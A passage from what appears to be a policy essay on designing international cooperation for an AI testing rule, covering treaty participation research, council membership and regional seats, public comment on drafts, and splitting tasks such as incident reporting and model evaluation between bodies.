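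Gilligan's argument is theoretical, but Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn, Vally Koubi and Gabriele Spilker studied more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They tested how separate features of depth affected the number of countries that joined. Specific obligations reduced participation. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, although the researchers had expected them to. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to increase membership.

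For the testing rule, this suggests that a precise threshold would lead some countries not to join, and that help with testing or computing power could persuade some of them to join after all. The result on monitoring is harder to apply to AI. Under many environmental treaties, governments report on themselves, which is much less intrusive than letting outsiders examine an unreleased model. Governments also write treaties with likely members in mind, so they may have reserved strong monitoring for groups they already expected to accept it. The study measured which countries joined, but not whether they complied.

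### Giving outsiders a part

Open accession is the easiest concession to make because it takes no time during the negotiation, but it gives latecomers no say over the original terms. The rules for joining also vary. A country that took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention needs an invitation to join, and every existing party has to consent. WAICO's Council can admit a new member by a two-thirds vote.

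A small council can give countries that would otherwise be left out a shared vote by reserving seats for regions. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, has a board of 24, half of them from developing countries. One seat belongs to small island states and another to the least developed countries. A council for the testing rule could do something similar and still be small enough to meet every month. States would have to agree on how to divide the seats, and a government whose neighbour held the regional seat might not feel represented.

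Small groups can also publish their drafts. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that writes standards for banks, regularly asks for comments before it finishes a text. A sixty-day comment period would be a short delay compared with the year the climate negotiators lost after Copenhagen. Outsiders could comment but not vote, as in the regional groups of the Financial Stability Board. Publishing drafts would also give negotiators less room to make quiet concessions.

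A more ambitious answer is to divide the work. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperating on specific subjects without waiting for comprehensive agreement on broad principles. For the testing rule, a broad body could handle tasks that benefit from wide membership, while a smaller body could handle those that need frequent decisions.

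| Task | Who would do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research | The UN's scientific panel | It already exists and draws experts from every region |
| Collecting incident reports | A body open to all states | Harm can appear first in any country |
| Setting the threshold and tests | A council with host states and regional seats | The details need frequent updates |
| Examining unreleased models | National evaluators whom the council accepts | Few governments will share secrets with 192 others |

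Having more member countries can make an incident system faster. If a dangerous fault is equally likely to appear first in any of 193 countries, a network of 20 has about a 10 per cent chance of including the country where it appears first, and a network of 150 has about a 78 per cent chance. The real difference would be smaller, because people in large, rich countries use AI more. Reports would need some filtering, since a detailed account of how a model attacked a bank could help the next attacker.

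Members of a body that only collects evidence may be dissatisfied, because they would supply the reports while a council on which most of them had no seat decided what to do. One remedy would be to let a council member from any region force a vote on a danger the reports revealed. Another would be to give governments the power Mottley wants, to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. A government could then refuse a model the council had approved, without anyone else's agreement.
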